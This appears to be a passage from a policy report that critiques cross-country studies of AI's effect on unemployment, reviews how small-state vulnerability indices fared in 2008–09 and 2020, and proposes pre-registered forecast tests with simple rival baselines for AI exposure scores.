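In *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026, Isaac Centre for Public Policy, Ashoka University) looked for effects of AI on unemployment in 133 countries from 2010 to 2024. They scored each country's exposure using the jobs its people held in 2010, so that later changes caused by AI could not affect the score. They then compared how unemployment changed in more and less exposed countries after 2018, when earlier forms of AI were spreading, and after 2022, when chatbots arrived.

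After 2018, unemployment fell about 0.6 percentage points more in a country whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. After 2022, there was no statistically significant difference. Paul and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that AI helped workers more than it replaced them.

Paul and colleagues found that unemployment fell faster after 2018 in countries more exposed to AI, but their own check casts doubt on AI as the cause. They compared average unemployment in 2014–16 with 2017–19 and found that it had already been falling faster in the more exposed countries, by about as much as after 2018. The check is imperfect because two of its years overlap with the period that starts in 2018, but few employers can have changed their staffing because of AI by 2019. A more likely explanation is that richer countries, which are more exposed because they have more office workers,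 were still recovering from the financial crisis. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the recovery.

The result for the years after 2022 is inconclusive. For a country whose exposure is one standard deviation higher, the plausible effect on unemployment ranges from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.8, which would be a serious loss of jobs. Paul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is little support for policies that prepare for displacement in advance. Their data cannot justify that conclusion, because they are consistent with the technology being either harmless or damaging.

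Paul and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of chatbots by using an index of governments' readiness for AI as an *instrument*, a variable that should affect unemployment only through AI. The index is a poor choice because it largely measures how well a government works, and a competent government can reduce unemployment in many other ways.

National unemployment is also too broad a measure to show damage to one industry or city. Paul and colleagues put India's formal IT services workforce at about 5.4 million. If a fifth of these workers lost their jobs and none found another, India's unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, because its labour force is roughly 600 million.

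Hiring reacts sooner than total employment. The 10% fall in employers' demand for highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific is compatible with Georgieva's view that the job market as a whole shows no effect yet. Suppose a country has five million workers, one million of them in highly exposed occupations, and 15% of that million leave their jobs each year. Employers would normally hire 150,000 replacements. If they hire only 135,000, which is 10% fewer, employment in the exposed occupations falls by 1.5% in a year. Total employment falls by only 0.3%, and growing demand for people who can use AI could easily hide that.

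American figures for 22- to 25-year-olds suggest that the gap is largest for people looking for their first job. So far, the best evidence for the scores comes from comparing occupations within a country. National average scores have not yet predicted a difference in jobs between countries that anyone can confidently attribute to AI.

### The record in 2008–09 and 2020

Indices of small-state vulnerability have existed for longer, and the states they single out have fared as expected. *Economic vulnerability and resilience of small states* cites large past swings in output as evidence that small developing states are vulnerable. UNCTAD's *Economic trends* describes the same volatility in small island states, with the largest collapse in 2008–09 and the worst damage in the Caribbean.

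Using past volatility to test an index can be circular, however. *Possible Development and Uses of Multi-Dimensional Vulnerability Indices* (Guillaumont and Wagner, 2021) recommends that an index measure both a country's exposure to shocks and how likely those shocks are, judged mainly by how often they occurred in the past. That may be sensible for allocating aid, but an index that includes past instability will match past instability whether or not it can predict anything. The UN's index has this problem because one of its indicators is the instability of export earnings.

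Briguglio's Economic Vulnerability Index is easier to test because it relies mostly on trade structure. Its current scores use trade data from 2009 to 2019, so they can be tested against the economic effects of the pandemic but not those of the financial crisis. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, and two other organisations give estimates of how much small states' economies shrank in 2020.

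| Estimate | Small states | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The Commonwealth | 7.2% (its small members) | 3.3% (world) |
| Down To Earth, reporting UNCTAD | 9% (small island developing states) | 3.3% (other developing countries) |
| Island Innovation | 7.1% (small island developing states) | 4.4% (other developing countries) |

The estimates differ, partly because some date from before the final figures, but in each of them small states lost far more than the comparison group. In a policy brief, the United Nations economists Rashid, Ng and Cheng had predicted that small islands would have the deepest recessions of 2020 because these economies are small, very open and dependent on a few rich countries. Briguglio's index was built to capture the same features, and the forecast was right for the group.

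That success does not show that the index works, since a list of the world's smallest countries would have given much the same warning. It is harder to predict which small states will suffer most. In 2020 Caribbean states did, which the Commonwealth attributes to tourism. A small country that earned as much of its income from natural gas or medicines as Barbados earns from tourists would have had an equally concentrated economy but fared differently that year. An index that does not specify the shock cannot distinguish between two such economies, which is why the illustrative index replaces export concentration with AI-exposed exports.

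The evidence on resilience is thinner. In *Growth with Resilience in East Asia and the 2008–2009 Global Recession*, Briguglio and Piccinino found that East Asia scored higher than the United States and the European Union on an index of the ability to absorb shocks while growing. They suggest that this may explain why the recession was milder in East Asia. But they proposed this explanation after the recession, and three regions are too few to rule out other causes. For instance, American and European banks held far more of the mortgage investments that set off the crisis than East Asian banks did.

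Past crises can also be a poor guide to new ones. Didier, Hevia and Schmukler (2012), in *How Resilient Were Emerging Economies to the Global Crisis?*, found that emerging economies responded differently in 2008–09 than they had to earlier global shocks. A forecast based on the earlier pattern would have been wrong, even though the shock was another recession.

### Why transformative AI could break these patterns

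Transformative AI would differ from anything in these tests, beginning with its size. The existing studies measure the effects of tools that do a small part of most people's work, and a relationship that holds for small changes can reverse for large ones. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in an occupation, and demand for its output grows to *D* times the old level. The number of jobs changes by a factor of:

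jobs = D × (1 − s)

If AI does 20% of the work and lower prices raise demand by 30%, jobs grow by 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If AI does 90% of the work, jobs fall by 70% even if demand triples (3 × 0.1 = 0.3). Demand would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. A researcher with data only from the first stage would find that more exposed jobs grew, and might forecast further growth in the second. This is one reason that low unemployment in exposed countries so far isn't reassuring.

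Comparing countries with one another also hides any effect they share. If AI raised unemployment by five points in highly exposed countries and by four points elsewhere, Paul and colleagues' method would detect only the one-point difference, because their equation subtracts whatever happened to all countries in a given year. Gambacorta and colleagues' equation similarly subtracts whatever happened to a whole economy. Both methods are sound ways to study a technology that arrives unevenly, but they would miss most of the effect of transformative AI if it arrived everywhere at once.

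The financial crisis and the pandemic also hit most countries at the same time, so they offer some guidance. But most foreign customers who stopped buying later returned. Tourists had a reason to go back to Barbados when travel resumed, while a company whose AI now answers its calls has no such reason to go back to Manila. A good record in 2009 or 2020 would therefore not show that a country could cope with a permanent loss.

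The old record is more relevant to a crash in AI investment. Georgieva warns that a fall in the value of AI companies could spread around the world, because investors in many countries own their shares. Such a crash would resemble 2008, and countries with open economies and few industries would probably suffer most again, along with chip exporters.

### What a fair forecast test would look like

A fair test would start with forecasts that researchers publish before the outcomes are known. Murugan and colleagues say that their score does not forecast adoption, wages or job losses, so anyone who wants to use it that way has to add a prediction of the direction and size of the change. For example, "Clerical employment among Luxembourgers under 25 will fall by at least 10% by 2029" could turn out to be wrong, unlike "Luxembourg is highly exposed."

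The outcomes used to test exposure scores should match the ways AI reaches an economy. For labour shocks, the best outcomes to track are hiring and youth employment in exposed occupations. For demand shocks, they are remittances and export earnings from computer and business services. Platform shocks are harder to test because nobody can predict when a supplier will withdraw. A forecaster could still list in advance the countries that would lose the most output in the first week of a cut-off, then check the list if one happens.

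Each forecast also needs a simple rival to beat. For exposure scores, the rival should use only income and the white-collar share of jobs. For vulnerability indices, it should use population and income, and for either, a forecast that last year's trend will continue is worth including. Researchers can then calculate how much the index improves on the rival:

improvement = 1 − (index's error / rival's error)²

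A score of 0 means that the index predicts no better than its rival, a negative score means that it predicts worse, and 1 would be a perfect forecast. An index that could not score above 0 against a good rival would not be worth maintaining. The Atlas scored 0.24 on the World Bank survey and 0.15 on the Eurostat survey, although the rival in the World Bank comparison was too weak.

Testing the equation by leaving out one country at a time would be too lenient. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador all rely on remittances from the United States, so a recession there would hit all three. If a researcher left out only Honduras, the equation would already reflect most of what happened there, because it would include the other two. A better test would leave out all the countries that depend on the same foreign economy together. This would also count the evidence more accurately, since three countries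 hit by one American recession amount to little more than one observation.

Forecasts should also depend on how far AI advances. If someone predicts heavy losses for the Philippines and AI stalls, the failed forecast is evidence about AI progress, not about the index. Researchers could publish one set of forecasts that assumes the best agents complete, say, half of the projects on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027, and another that assumes they complete nine in ten. Only the set whose assumption matched events would count. A disappointing result would then be harder to blame on AI having advanced differently than expected.

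The main obstacle to testing the scores is the employment data. Most of the figures behind Murugan and colleagues' scores are for 2024 or 2025, but the oldest are from 2009. A test of whether clerical jobs disappear between 2027 and 2029 can only use countries that count those jobs every year, so it would be least reliable for the poor countries whose scores are already the most uncertain.
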